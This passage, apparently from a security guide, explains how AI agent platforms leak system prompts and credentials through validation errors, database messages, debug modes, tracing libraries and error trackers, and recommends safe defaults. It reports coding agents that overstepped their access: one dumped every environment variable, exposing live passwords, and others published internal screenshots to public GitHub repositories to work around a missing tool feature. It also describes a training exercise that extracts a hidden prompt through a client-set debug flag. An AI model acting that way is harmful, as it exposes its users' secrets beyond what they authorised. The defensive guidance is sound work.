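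A warning suits less certain findings, because dismissing a wrong one takes the editor only a click. There is some evidence that people need the help. Rahman and colleagues asked 50 people, mostly developers and testers, to submit issue reports and look out for secrets in them. Without a tool to warn them, 66% still submitted secrets they had overlooked. The study doesn't show how often people would ignore the warnings after months of daily use, when nobody has told them to look for secrets.

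Replacing the secret with a reference is the most helpful response, because the manager presumably pasted the key for a reason. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents from connected components, lets users store a key as a global variable. According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, the tool then keeps either an encrypted value or a reference to a key stored elsewhere. Administrators can also set `LANGFLOW_REMOVE_API_KEYS=True` to omit API keys and tokens from the agent data in Langflow's database, and users can leave keys out of exported files.

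The setting works only on fields that Langflow recognizes as holding keys, and Langflow missed some. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6597* (2026) describes the flaw, which affected versions up to 1.8.3. According to VulDB's *Submit #791920*, Langflow chose the fields by name, so a field called `password` or `db_password` kept its plain-text value even if the component's definition marked it as a password. Emptying every field with that mark would have been safer. Neither approach would find a key inside a system prompt, because the prompt field's name doesn't suggest a secret and the platform can't empty the field without losing the prompt.

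Automatically replacing a secret in a prompt with a reference can still expose the secret. For example, the platform might move the payment key to a secrets store and leave `{{payments_key}}` in the sentence. If it fills in the real value before each model call, the stored prompt doesn't contain the key, but the key still reaches the model, its provider and any trace of the call. The reference belongs in the settings of the tool that makes the payment. The platform should mark the sentence in the prompt and ask the manager to rewrite it.

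### Secrets that scanners miss and secrets that they repeat

Passwords in plain sentences are the hardest to detect. Suppose the refund prompt contains "log in to the help desk as refunds, password bluekettle7". The password has no known format, and its entropy is 2.66, well below that of "thank you for waiting". A scanner can detect it only from the word "password" before it. If the manager writes "our usual login, bluekettle7" instead, the scanner will probably miss it. A note under the editor explaining where credentials belong may prevent more of these leaks than any scanning rule.

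Spaces and encoding hide keys from pattern rules. When de Bourcy and colleagues gave Privacy Filter personal details and secrets with unusual spaces inside them, its recall was 63%. Chen and colleagues show a skill whose author stored a client secret in Base64, a reversible way to write data as letters and digits. A scanner can decode strings that look like Base64 and scan the result. It can also join short fragments before scanning, although this will produce more false alarms. Encryption is harder to handle. In Gorijala's test, only SecretSifter recovered the 37 encrypted values, and the decryption key was in the same code.

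Platforms usually scan only the text someone is saving now. If the manager pasted the payment key into version 3 before the platform had a rule for it, versions 3 to 8 are not checked against that rule until somebody restores one. Each new rule should therefore trigger a background scan of all versions, drafts, clones and archived agents. Old keys still need to be found, since GitGuardian found in January 2026 that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked. Clones need scanning too, because after developers removed credentials from the skills that Chen and colleagues had reported, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

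A scanner can also leak the secrets it finds. Privacy Filter's detailed output repeats the entire input and then lists each detected secret again, so a developer who logs that output stores the key twice more. SecretSifter can send its findings to an outside language model for review if the operator switches this on. It shortens values of more than 40 characters first, but it would send the 21-character payment key whole.

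A finding needs only enough information to locate the secret and recognize it elsewhere:

```
{
  "agent": "agent_41",
  "field": "system",
  "rule": "payments-live-key",
  "start": 3112,
  "length": 21,
  "fingerprint": "b81f09c4..."
}
```

The fingerprint is a keyed hash, a short code computed from the secret and the platform's own private key. The same secret always produces the same code, so the platform can find other copies of the payment key and recognize strings that someone editing the prompt has already dismissed. If the hash had no key, someone who stole the findings could guess weak passwords and check each guess. The warning in the editor doesn't have to include the secret either, because the manager's browser already has the prompt and can highlight the 21 characters by position.

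## Keep the prompt out of error messages

A secret scanner can't check a prompt if the save fails before the scanner runs. The software that rejects the save often copies the rejected text into an error message, which can expose the prompt in a browser, a server log or an engineer's inbox.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalog of software flaws, lists this problem as CWE-209, "Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information". OWASP's Top 10 for web applications, which is separate from its list for LLM applications, also covers it. The 2021 edition put CWE-209 under Insecure Design, and the 2025 edition moved it to a new category, Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions (A10). Reviewers can use these labels to file a finding, but the labels don't show how often prompts leak this way.

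### A save with a missing field

Suppose the support manager has just pasted the payment key into the refund prompt. The editor's list of models fails to load, the manager presses Save anyway, and the browser sends a configuration without the required `model` field:

```
{
  "name": "Refund assistant",
  "system": "... call the payments service with key pay_live_FAKE7Q2M9X4T. ...",
  "tools": ["look_up_order", "issue_refund"]
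}
```

The platform's server uses FastAPI, a Python framework for web APIs, which checks incoming data with a library called Pydantic. Pydantic describes each problem with a type, a location, a message and an `input`, the value it was checking. A missing field has no value, so Pydantic sets `input` to the whole object that should have contained the field. In an example in Pydantic's *Error Handling*, the error for one missing number includes all four of the other fields.

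FastAPI's default handler sends this list of errors to the client, according to *Handling validation errors*, a guide that quotes the handler's code. The manager's browser therefore receives something like this:

```
{
  "detail": [{
    "type": "missing",
    "loc": ["body", "model"],
    "msg": "Field required",
    "input": {
      "name": "Refund assistant",
      "system": "... key pay_live_FAKE7Q2M9X4T. ...",
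      "tools": ["look_up_order", "issue_refund"]
    }
  }]
}
```

Developers may not expect this, because the sample responses in FastAPI's *Handling Errors* use an older format that has no `input` field. *FastAPI 422 Unprocessable Entity* (2026) shows the newer format. FastAPI's page also includes a sample handler that returns the whole request body with the errors. The handler is meant for development, but a team that copied it into production could send the prompt back twice.

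FastAPI checks the request before it runs the platform's own save function. If only that function calls the secret scanner, the scanner never runs on this request, and the response already contains the key.

The manager typed the text, so sending it back tells the manager nothing new. But error messages tend to travel further than successful responses. The manager may paste this one into a support ticket, and a gateway that logs only failed requests will keep it. In two related cases, the error also discloses something that the recipient didn't already have:

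- The manager's page sends only the changed fields, and the server merges them with the stored record before checking the result. If the platform returns the error list, the editor receives the stored help desk token, which was supposed to be write-only.
- The developers release a version that requires a new `language` field, which older agents lack. When a customer opens the refund chat, the server loads the old record and the check fails. FastAPI treats this as an internal fault and by default sends only "Internal Server Error". But if the team has installed a catch-all handler that returns the text of any exception, the customer gets part of the stored configuration.

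### Settings that hide the input

Pydantic's *Configuration* describes a setting, `hide_input_in_errors`, that hides inputs when printing errors. It is off by default. With it on, the printed error for the failed save ends in `[type=missing]` and omits the input value and its type. Pydantic's test suite checks for the same effect on printed messages.

FastAPI's handler, though, calls `errors()` to get the structured list instead of printing the exception, and Pydantic's description of the setting doesn't cover that list. A team should assume that the setting leaves the browser's response unchanged, and then test that assumption. *Understanding validation errors* explains that `errors()` has its own option, `include_input`, which is on by default.

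Pydantic shortens long values when it prints an error, keeping only the beginning and end. The payment key is in the middle of the prompt, so it would be missing from the log line but still appear in the response. An engineer who checked only the log would wrongly conclude that these errors don't leak the key.

Declaring a field as secret doesn't solve the problem either. Pydantic's `SecretStr` type shows asterisks in place of the value, but Pydantic's *Secret Types* gives an example where a value of the wrong type fails the check and appears unmasked in the error. Vault, HashiCorp's server for storing secrets, had a similar fault. In the forum thread *Potentially sensitive data is printed to the vault logs*, a user shows that when Vault received plain text instead of a map, it wrote the text to its log. The user first noticed this in version 1.3 and still saw it in 1.9.2.

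Zod, a validation library for TypeScript, has a safer default. Since version 4, it leaves the input out of its errors unless a developer sets `reportInput`, to prevent accidental logging of sensitive data. For the failed save it would produce roughly this:

```
{
  "code": "invalid_type",
  "expected": "string",
  "path": ["model"],
  "message": "Invalid input: expected string, received undefined"
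}
```

The manager can fix the save with this information. Some text from the client can still appear in the error message, because Zod names any unexpected fields it rejects, and a developer's custom message may include the value.

Some requests fail even earlier, when the server can't parse the JSON. Web frameworks often hide sensitive values in logs by field name, but broken JSON has no reliable field names to match. In *Configuration flag to conceal request body on parse errors*, a proposal for the framework Ruby on Rails, one participant objected that it isn't sensible to parse malformed JSON and hide parts of it. The proposer agreed, and argued for treating any malformed body as sensitive and logging none of it in production. The same rule is right for agent configurations, since any part of the broken text may belong to a prompt.

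### What the database adds

Suppose instead that the platform's code treats `model` as optional, while the database requires it. The request passes the first check, and PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, rejects the change:

```
ERROR:  null value in column "model" of relation "agents"
        violates not-null constraint
DETAIL: Failing row contains (41, Refund assistant, null, You help
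        customers of the shop with returns and refunds. Be warm...,
        hd_FAKE5T8W2K).
```

PostgreSQL cuts each value in the failing row to 64 bytes, so the error message contains only the first sentence or so of the prompt and not the payment key, which comes much later. The help desk token is short enough to appear in full. The manager's request never included it, but PostgreSQL includes the entire new row in the message. Truncation therefore protects long prompts better than credentials, unless the platform encrypts the credentials before storing them.

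By default, PostgreSQL also writes the failed statement to its server log. If the application passes values separately from the statement, the log contains placeholders such as `$1`, and the setting `log_parameter_max_length_on_error` keeps the values out by default. If the application pastes the prompt into the statement's text, the log includes all 6,000 characters. Pasting values this way also makes SQL injection possible.

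An administrator can set `log_error_verbosity` to `terse`, which keeps the failing-row detail out of the server log. The application still receives the detail and may log it.

Many Python applications access their database through the SQLAlchemy library. When a statement fails, SQLAlchemy adds the SQL and its parameters to the exception's text. It shortens a long value to about 150 characters from each end, which still reveals more of the prompt than PostgreSQL's message does. Setting `hide_parameters=True` removes the parameters from the exception's text and from SQLAlchemy's own log. But the exception also contains PostgreSQL's original message, so the failing row and its credential token still leak if a team relies on this setting alone.

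Other databases have the same problem. Winters filed the ticket *Improve redaction of validation errors* as a major bug in MongoDB. MongoDB's developers resolved it in 2026 and released the fix for four versions of the database.

### Errors that carry the whole model request

The manager now enters the name of a model that the provider has retired. If the platform doesn't check the name, the save succeeds, and the first customer's message fails when the platform calls the provider.

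Developers often make that call with Vercel's AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit that works with many model providers. When a provider rejects a request, the toolkit raises an `APICallError`. Its `requestBodyValues` field contains the request the toolkit sent, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and the customer's messages. The field isn't cut to 64 bytes or 150 characters. The JavaScript runtime Node.js abbreviates deeply nested objects when it prints an error to the console, but a logger that converts the error to JSON normally writes everything.

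Retries multiply the copies of the prompt. By default, the toolkit tries a call up to three times if the fault looks temporary, and the final error includes the error from each attempt. The refund agent makes about 50 calls an hour, so if the provider is down for an hour and every call fails three times, the platform may log 150 copies.

The toolkit sends less error detail to browsers. If an error occurs while it streams an answer to a web page, it sends only "An error occurred." unless the developer supplies a function that writes a different message. Developers supply one because the standard message doesn't help them find the fault. If the function returns the whole error as JSON, the customer receives `requestBodyValues`. The function should instead recognize a few known faults and return a fixed sentence for each, such as "The assistant is busy. Please try again in a minute."

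Objects that combine a result with the request behind it also cause leaks when nothing has failed. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards calls to many model providers, let operators add guardrails and logged their output. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrail logging secret exposure incident*, the gateway did this without first removing internal request data, such as headers, which often carry API keys. If an operator's guardrail returned the full request, the headers went into spending logs and traces. Only people with access to those records could see the headers, but more people usually have that access than are entitled to the keys.

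### Debug modes

A debug mode is a setting that makes software show internal detail during development. Django, another Python web framework, has one for the whole application. With `DEBUG=True`, a failure produces a page showing the program's variables at that moment. A ticket in Django's issue tracker describes how an ordinary fault, such as an unreachable database, could put a user's password on that page. The password could also appear in error emails if an administrator had chosen to include the HTML report.

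Django's security team didn't treat this as a vulnerability because nobody should use `DEBUG=True` in production, the documentation already warns about the emails, and a user who triggered the page would see only their own password. The team still agreed that hiding the password would be an improvement. The argument that users see only their own data doesn't apply to a hosted agent. If a customer's message triggers a debug page while the server is running the refund agent, the variables on the page contain the shop's prompt.

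Some applications let any request turn on debugging. HackerDNA's *Client-Controlled Debug Mode Leaks the Hidden System Prompt* (2026) is a training exercise built around this mistake. The chat page sends a `debug` field with every message, and if the value is `true`, the server attaches the system prompt to its answer. The player can read the prompt by changing one word in the request, without having to persuade the model to reveal it.

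This exercise shows why a client must never control such a switch, but it isn't a real incident, so it doesn't show how common the flaw is. Anyone can edit the requests their browser sends, so removing the switch from the page wouldn't help. HackerDNA recommends ignoring any debug field from the client, controlling the feature through a server setting or an authenticated operator role, and raising an alert when someone tries to turn it on. On a platform with many customers, an operator's permission to debug one company's agents shouldn't give access to other companies' prompts.

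### Agents that respond to errors themselves

Programs usually stop on an unexpected error, but an agent reads the message and tries something else, as the refund agent does when `issue_refund` fails. If the platform passes the raw exception to the model, the customer can ask what went wrong, and the model may repeat the database message, including the help desk token. Quarkslab's testers obtained internal data from a support assistant in a similar way. A tool should therefore return a short result such as "refund unavailable, open a ticket".

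Coding agents have wider access, so their attempts to get around a failure can do more damage. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reports on TechRadar that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the PC's variables instead and leaked live passwords. The variables were presumably environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to programs. Developers often keep keys in them. When an assistant lists them all to find one setting, every value enters its conversation and normally goes to the model provider.

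TechRadar tagged the article with a product from NordLayer, a network-security company, so the account may come from a vendor with an interest in the problem. The account is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the sequence of events it describes is plausible.

A better-documented case has the same cause. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that developers' AI agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations to GitHub. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of their changes, but GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach images to a proposed change. The agents instead created public repositories and linked to the pictures there. In Glow's laboratory test, the agent gave the missing feature as its reason for creating "a new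 public repo".

Heaton notes that tools that search for leaked passwords read text but not pictures. Glow also found 93% of the cases under employees' personal usernames, so a check of the company's own GitHub account would miss them. If one of those developers had been working on the agent editor, the screenshot could have shown the refund prompt, and a scanner would have missed the payment key in it.

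Better error messages can help a little. "Configuration file missing. Stop and ask the user." gives the agent a harmless next step, while a bare "file not found" may prompt it to search. But the model may ignore the instruction, so the operator also has to limit what the agent can reach. NVIDIA's security guidance, like OWASP's, recommends keeping secrets in a separate system. Attackers are another reason to do this. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes malware that persists through coding-agent sessions and searches for more than 80 environment variables.

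### A safe error for the failed save

The manager needs to know which field to fix, and an engineer needs to be able to find the event. Neither needs a copy of the prompt. The server can send this:

```
{
  "error": "AGENT_INVALID",
  "message": "The agent was not saved. Check the fields listed.",
  "fields": [{ "field": "model", "problem": "required" }],
  "reference": "E-7F3K29"
}
```

The message is fixed text, the error code lets a script respond to the fault, and the reference is a random code that also appears in the log. When the manager quotes it to support, an engineer can find this record:

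```
{
  "reference": "E-7F3K29",
  "error": "AGENT_INVALID",
  "agent": "agent_41",
  "fields": [{ "field": "model", "problem": "missing" }],
  "prompt_length": 6000,
  "code_location": "agents/save.py, line 88",
  "release": "2026-12-01"
}
```

The server should build both from lists of permitted fields, as with the replies that return an agent's record. FastAPI's page includes a handler that returns only each field's location and message, which is much safer than the default but still needs two changes for an agent platform. The location can contain a field name that the client invented, so the server should return only field names that it defines. The message can contain the rejected value if a custom check quotes it, so the server should instead use a prewritten sentence for that type of error.

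The platform has to remove internal detail before it calls the logger. It is usually safe to log the exception's type and the line of code, but not its full text, because SQLAlchemy and PostgreSQL include values in that text. Python also prints the earlier exception when one exception causes another, so replacing the last message with a harmless one may leave the original above it. An error tracker may collect variables and request bodies no matter what the handler does.

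One shared handler should do this work for all routes. Safir, a library that the Rubin Observatory's developers use with FastAPI, is a good model. Its *Handling HTTP errors with FastAPI* describes how developers derive their exceptions from a common class, and a single global handler turns them into structured responses. New routes then get the safe format automatically. Quart-Schema's *Handling validation errors* describes a safe default for another Python framework, where a failed check produces a plain "bad request" unless developers choose to reveal more.

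### Force each failure in a test

Ordinary tests rarely reveal these leaks, because most check that valid saves work. A team can force the failures on a test copy of the platform, using a prompt with one unusual phrase within the first 60 characters, another in the middle and a third at the very end. Searching only for a phrase in the middle would miss the shortened copies from PostgreSQL and SQLAlchemy.

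| Failure | How to force it | Where to search |
|---|---|---|
| Broken JSON | Send a save request without its last bracket | Response and server log |
| Missing field | Leave out `model` | Response and server log |
| Prompt too long | Exceed the limit by one character, so that the prompt itself is the rejected value | Response and server log |
| Database rejection | Bypass the first check and write a record without a model | Response, application log and database log |
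| Old record fails to load | Remove a required field from a stored agent, then open it as a customer | Customer's browser and server log |
| Provider rejection | Enter a model name that doesn't exist, then start a chat | Customer's browser and application log |
| Tool failure | Make the refund tool raise an exception, then ask the agent what happened | The agent's reply |
| Debug request | Add `"debug": true` to a chat message | Response |

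The test record should also contain a short fake token, because the database test may expose the token even if it exposes little of the prompt. The tests should run after every upgrade of a framework or database driver, since a new version can change what an error includes.

### When an engineer needs the value

Engineers often object, with some justification, that short errors make faults harder to fix. If a program handles thousands of records, a warning that a field contains text instead of a number is hard to act on unless it identifies the bad record. A contributor to Pydantic proposed adding the offending value to a warning that had listed only the expected and actual types, and the maintainers accepted the change about two weeks later (BoxyUwU, 2024, *Show value of wrongly typed in serialization warning*).

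For most failed saves, the agent's ID, the field's name and the type of fault are enough to identify the problem. The platform can also log values that can't contain free text, such as the prompt's length, or a model name if it is on the platform's own list. If the fault is an invalid character in the prompt, the log can give the character's position and numeric code, for example "character 3,112, code 0". An engineer can then fix the parser without reading the surrounding text.

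Some faults depend on the prompt's wording. If an unusual combination of braces in the prompt breaks a template, for example, the engineer will probably have to see the text. The manager still has the unsaved draft in the editor and can share it with that engineer for a day, under the usual edit permission and with a record of who opened it. This may delay the repair by an hour or two, but it keeps the prompt out of the logs for all the other failed saves, most of which nobody will ever investigate.

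## Choose what logs, traces and error trackers record

Safe error messages only cover the text that a platform's developers write. Most platforms also run monitoring tools that collect data automatically, including from calls that succeed. If one of these tools records the model's full input, it stores the refund agent's system prompt 1,200 times a day. An engineer investigating slow answers can then read the prompt in any of those traces.

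### What the OpenTelemetry conventions recommend

OpenTelemetry's conventions give the attributes on a span standard names, so that tools from different companies can read the same traces. They also give each attribute a requirement level. A tracing library should normally record "recommended" attributes, but should record "opt-in" attributes only if a developer asks for them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* puts the system prompt in `gen_ai.system_instructions`, an opt-in attribute, and warns that it may contain sensitive information. The customer's messages and the model's answers are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry made these attributes opt-in because the text is sensitive and often large, and because a company may want to give different people access to it than to operational data.

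A library that follows these rules can still record parts of the hidden context. A tool's description is a recommended attribute on the span for a tool call, so it appears in traces unless someone removes it. If the support manager moved the $200 limit from the prompt into the description of `issue_refund`, the limit would appear in the trace of every refund request.

Leaving `gen_ai.system_instructions` off may not keep the system prompt out of telemetry. That attribute is for providers that accept the system prompt separately from the conversation. If the platform instead sends the prompt as the first message, the library should record it in `gen_ai.input.messages`. A team that records messages to see what customers ask would then record the system prompt too.

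Error text can also carry sensitive data into a trace. The conventions specify a short error type, such as `timeout`, but GCVE lists a flaw in OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation, a tool that observes programs from within the operating system. Before version 0.9.0, the tool copied raw error text from Redis, a database often used as a cache, into the span's status message. That text could include tokens or personal data, and the opt-in settings for prompts don't cover it.

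Recording the system prompt is also opt-in on `create_agent`, the span for an agent's creation. But OpenTelemetry advises libraries to record the agent's ID and version number there whenever the application supplies them. An authorized editor can use those two values to look up the exact prompt in the version history, and nobody else learns anything from them.

### Three ways to handle the content

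OpenTelemetry describes three options for prompts, messages and answers:

1. Don't record them. This is the default.
2. Record them on the span. This suits test environments, or systems with manageable volumes whose telemetry storage meets any privacy rules that apply.
3. Store them elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive content.

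For one call to the refund agent, the three spans might look like this:

```
1. agent_41, version 10, 2.1 seconds, 1,900 tokens
2. agent_41, version 10, 2.1 seconds, 1,900 tokens,
   "You help customers of the shop with ..." (6,000 characters)
3. agent_41, version 10, 2.1 seconds, 1,900 tokens,
   content: store/2026-12-04/8f31
```

The third option protects the prompt only if the separate store has its own permissions. If everyone who can open the trace can also follow the reference, the prompt has the same readers as before.

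In the third option, the tracing library can call a hook, a function that the platform's developers supply to upload the content. OpenTelemetry recommends calling the hook for every model call, even if the team uses sampling to keep only some of the traces. A team that keeps 5% of its traces would therefore still upload the content of every call, unless someone programmed the hook to skip some. The hook should also work independently of the opt-in settings, so a reviewer who finds those settings off still has to check for a hook.

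A hook can change the content before the library records it, so it is a convenient place to replace the system prompt with a version number while keeping the customer's question.

### Attribute names that still change

In 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI from the main collection to a new repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and says it lets these conventions develop on their own schedule. As of August 21, 2026, they still had "Development" status and the new repository had no official release.

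Older telemetry libraries could put the model's input in an attribute called `gen_ai.prompt`, which OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists as deprecated. OpenTelemetry told existing libraries to keep using their old conventions by default, until a developer selects the new ones through the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting. Two services on one platform can therefore store the same prompt under different names, and a filter that removes only `gen_ai.system_instructions` would miss one copy. It is safer to list the attributes that may leave the platform and drop the rest.

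OpenTelemetry used to advise libraries against recording tool definitions by default. It later narrowed this advice to the definitions' optional properties, so a library upgrade could add the names of all the agent's tools to every trace.

### What common tools record unless told otherwise

OpenTelemetry's rule is a recommendation, and many products do the opposite. *The AI Observability Leak*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes hosted tracing services that capture the entire request and response by default. In one example, a security team discovered that its company was sending full prompts and responses to an outside logging service, including payment keys that support staff had pasted by accident. An engineer had set up the connection during a hackathon, and the company had never signed a data-processing agreement with the service. The post doesn't name the company, so nobody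 can check the story, but the setup it describes takes only a few minutes.

The table gives the 2025 defaults of seven tools. OpenLLMetry is a set of OpenTelemetry libraries for model calls, LangSmith and Langfuse store and display traces, CrewAI is a framework for teams of agents, and Sentry is an error tracker. An SDK (software development kit) is the library that a company supplies to developers. New versions can change any of these defaults, so it is best to check the settings in the last column for the installed version.

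| Tool | When it starts recording | Does it record the system prompt by default? | Settings to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | As soon as an agent runs | Yes, directly or through a stored response | `trace_include_sensitive_data` |
| Vercel AI SDK | When a developer enables telemetry | Yes, once enabled | `recordInputs` |
| OpenLLMetry | When a developer initializes it | Yes | `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` |
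| LangSmith | When a developer enables tracing | Yes | `LANGSMITH_HIDE_INPUTS` |
| Langfuse | When a developer adds it to the code | Yes, if the prompt is part of a traced call's input | `capture_input` |
| CrewAI | As soon as a team of agents runs | No, only anonymous usage data | `share_crew` |
| Sentry for Python | When a developer initializes it | Often in error reports; not in traces of model calls | `include_local_variables`, `max_request_body_size`, `send_default_pii` |

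The first five tools record the system prompt by default. OpenAI's SDK is the easiest to overlook because its tracing is also on by default. Developers have to turn on tracing in the other four, but those who do so only to count tokens or measure delays will also record the system prompt.

CrewAI was more cautious. But if someone turns on `share_crew`, the framework sends its maker details such as each agent's goal and backstory, which it uses to build the system prompt. Because this data goes to an outside company, the shop's engineers may never notice that it was sent.

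Most of these settings hide the whole input, including the customer's message. A team that needs the messages but not the system prompt has to separate the two with a hook or a filter.

Documentation can lag behind the code, so a developer should also look at what the installed version sends. OpenTelemetry libraries can print spans to the screen instead of exporting them. Running one test call this way and reading the output takes about ten minutes and is worth repeating after each upgrade.

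### What an error tracker collects

An error tracker usually gets its data from a stack trace, the list of functions that were running when an exception occurred. Sentry's Python SDK attached the local variables of each function by default in 2025. Suppose the support manager saves the prompt with the payment key in it, and the secret scanner crashes on an unusual character. The report could contain this:

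```
save_agent         body   = {"name": "Refund assistant", "system": "..."}
check_fields       config = {"name": "Refund assistant", "system": "..."}
scan_for_secrets   text   = "... key pay_live_FAKE7Q2M9X4T. ..."
```

That makes three copies of the prompt, one for each function. The SDK could attach the request body as a fourth, because its default limit for bodies was about 10,000 bytes and the refund agent's configuration fits within that. Because the save fails, the key never reaches the platform's database, but it does reach the error tracker, which is often run by an outside company, and everyone who can read the tracker's reports. Some trackers shorten long values, but this may not remove the key if a function has already split the prompt into lines or sentences, because the key is then in a short variable.

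The simplest solution is to stop the error tracker from capturing local variables and request bodies in every service that handles agent configurations or calls the model. The tracker can still record the details that a safe log entry would contain, such as the line of code and the reference code.

Services that never receive a prompt, such as the one that resizes product photos, can keep both settings on. Engineers then lose the variables only in services where a prompt could be among them.

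Analytics tools need the same check. The event logged when a user saves an agent needs the agent's ID, the new version number and the names of the changed fields, but not their old or new values. Some tools also record users' sessions for replay, so the team should exclude the prompt editor from those recordings.

### Monitoring pages that anyone can open

Some programs publish information about their own operation at a web address, and anyone can read it if the address doesn't require a login. llama.cpp, a free program for running open models, can run as a server whose `/slots` endpoint returns the text of current prompts. The endpoint is for debugging, and the program's documentation strongly advises against enabling it in production. UpGuard (2025), a security company, searched the internet for llama.cpp servers in March 2025. It found about 400 at any one time, and 117 addresses let anyone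 read `/slots`.

Of the 117 servers, 44 exposed no prompt and 50 showed the same stock test question about physics. UpGuard found no corporate data. The three servers with by far the longest prompts ran chatbots for erotic role-play. UpGuard read two of these once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages. It compared the first 100 characters of each and identified 108 different system prompts or story scenarios.

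UpGuard considers the overall risk from llama.cpp low because few servers are exposed. The method is still a concern because UpGuard sent nothing to the models, so no output filter or defensive instruction could have helped, and requests to a status page probably look like routine monitoring. If the shop ran the refund agent on an exposed server, a stranger could read the full prompt within a minute or so.

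A log database can also be open to the internet. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found one belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to Indusface, which sells web security, the database required no login and contained more than a million log lines, including chat histories, secret keys and system prompt templates. The claim about the templates deserves some caution because Indusface is describing another company's discovery, but one would expect to find them in the logs of a service that records full model inputs.

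Operators should put status pages, metrics pages and log databases on an internal network and require a login. When they check whether any route exposes the system prompt, they should include these addresses, because web frameworks often don't list routes that a monitoring tool has added.

### Which labels fit a finding

A reviewer who finds a prompt in a log can file it under CWE-532, "Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File". GCVE's *CWE-532* defines this weakness as a product writing sensitive information to a log file. The same fault can also fall under CWE-209, which covers error messages that contain sensitive information. For example, a failed save might send the payment key to the browser in an error message (CWE-209) and also write it to the server's log (CWE-532).

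The weakness is common. GCVE links 1,987 vulnerabilities to it, and Exploit Intel's *CWE-532* counts 1,137. The totals presumably differ because the databases cover different records. Exploit Intel's list includes a flaw in AutoGPT, a platform for building agents, rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity. But the label covers every kind of sensitive information, so these counts don't show how often software logs system prompts. The label also fits poorly if a prompt contains only lines that customers may read.

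OWASP uses a broader label, "Excessive Telemetry & Monitoring Leakage", for entry DSGAI14 in *GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations 2026* (2026), its guide to data risks in generative AI. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* explains that the guide contains 21 risks and isn't a top ten, so the number 14 doesn't indicate severity. Each entry describes an attack, what the attacker must be able to do and the damage. It then gives mitigations in three tiers, from foundational to advanced, and marks whether they apply to companies that buy AI systems, build them or both.

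As its title suggests, DSGAI14 covers collecting too much as well as leaking what was collected, so it is the better label for a platform that records every prompt in full when nobody has yet misused the records. CWE-532 is better for a single line of code that writes a key to a log. An audit based on OWASP's list for LLM applications would use LLM02 instead.

### How one prompt becomes 280,000 copies

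Suppose a larger retailer has an agent with the same 6,000-character prompt. The agent makes 20,000 model calls a day, and the company keeps full traces for 14 days:

```
20,000 calls × 14 days             = 280,000 copies
280,000 copies × 6,000 characters  ≈ 1.7 GB
```

The size assumes one byte per character, which is about right for English text. All 280,000 copies are identical unless someone edits the prompt, which is a stronger argument against storing them than cost, since 1.7 GB is cheap to store. If the company had saved three versions in those two weeks, the copies would contain only 18,000 characters of distinct text. A 20-character label on each trace, such as "agent_41, version 10", would identify the prompt and take up 5.6 MB in total.

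The copies also make a mistake harder to correct, because they remain after someone removes a payment key from the prompt. According to tianpan.co, LangSmith's hosted service keeps ordinary traces for 14 days but keeps traces with user feedback for 400, so the key could remain there for more than a year. If customers rate 2% of the calls, the service gains 400 of these long-lived traces a day and holds 160,000 after 400 days.

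A company may also negotiate zero data retention with its model provider and then defeat the purpose of that agreement by sending the same prompts to a tracing service that stores them for weeks, as tianpan.co points out.

A version number isn't always enough to reconstruct what the model received. Many platforms insert the date, the customer's name or a retrieved policy into the prompt before each call, so the trace also needs the IDs of any inserted documents. The version number can also be wrong. The intruder who reached McKinsey's Lilli platform could have rewritten prompts directly in the database, and traces would still have shown the old number. The platform can catch this by computing a keyed hash of the prompt each time it loads, as it does for detected secrets. If the hash for version 10 changes, someone has altered the text without saving a new version.

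### The case for recording everything

Security teams have good reasons to want complete records. Microsoft argues that user prompts and model responses are often the earliest sign of a new kind of attack, before anyone has written a rule to detect it. They can show when an agent stops following its user and starts obeying instructions an attacker hid in a document. They also help staff reconstruct attacks that unfolded over several messages.

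Prompt Risk DB reproduces similar advice from ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. The advice is that operators should log a model's inputs and outputs, along with an agent's intermediate steps, data access and tool use. Logging may also deter attackers who want to stay unnoticed.

Suppose a customer persuades the refund agent to request refunds for orders that arrived intact. The timings and token counts of those calls look normal, so an investigator has to read what the customer wrote, what the agent answered and what it passed to `issue_refund`. If the platform records none of this, the investigator can see the refunds but may never find out why the agent requested them.

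But these arguments mostly apply to text that changes from call to call. An investigator can identify which system prompt was in force from its version number and fingerprint. An auditor can look up the rules the agent followed on a given day in the version history, provided the platform keeps it long enough. For most debugging, an engineer with edit permission can open that version of the prompt next to the trace.

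The best reason to record the exact input is to diagnose a fault in how the platform assembles it, such as a template that inserts the wrong policy or cuts off the last paragraph. The stored prompt looks correct in that case, so the engineer has to see what the platform sent. This requires recording only one agent for a short time, not every agent permanently.

The conversation record is sensitive even without the system prompt, because it contains customers' personal details and any parts of the prompt that someone has managed to extract. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises logging who asked, which sources the system accessed and what it returned, while protecting the logs so that they don't become a new source of leaks.

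### A rule for access, sampling and retention

NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on the credentials that software uses, notes that there is no universal standard for how much prompt content to keep, and suggests choosing the minimum for a specific purpose. The purposes here differ enough to justify separate records. For the shop, the rule could look like this:

| Record | Contents | Who can read it | Which calls | Retention |
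|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | Agent ID, prompt version and fingerprint, model, tool names, timings, token counts, error codes | Engineers | All | 30 days |
| Conversation record | Customer's messages, answers, tool arguments and results, without the system prompt | Security staff, with a log of each access | All | 45 days, or until an open case ends |
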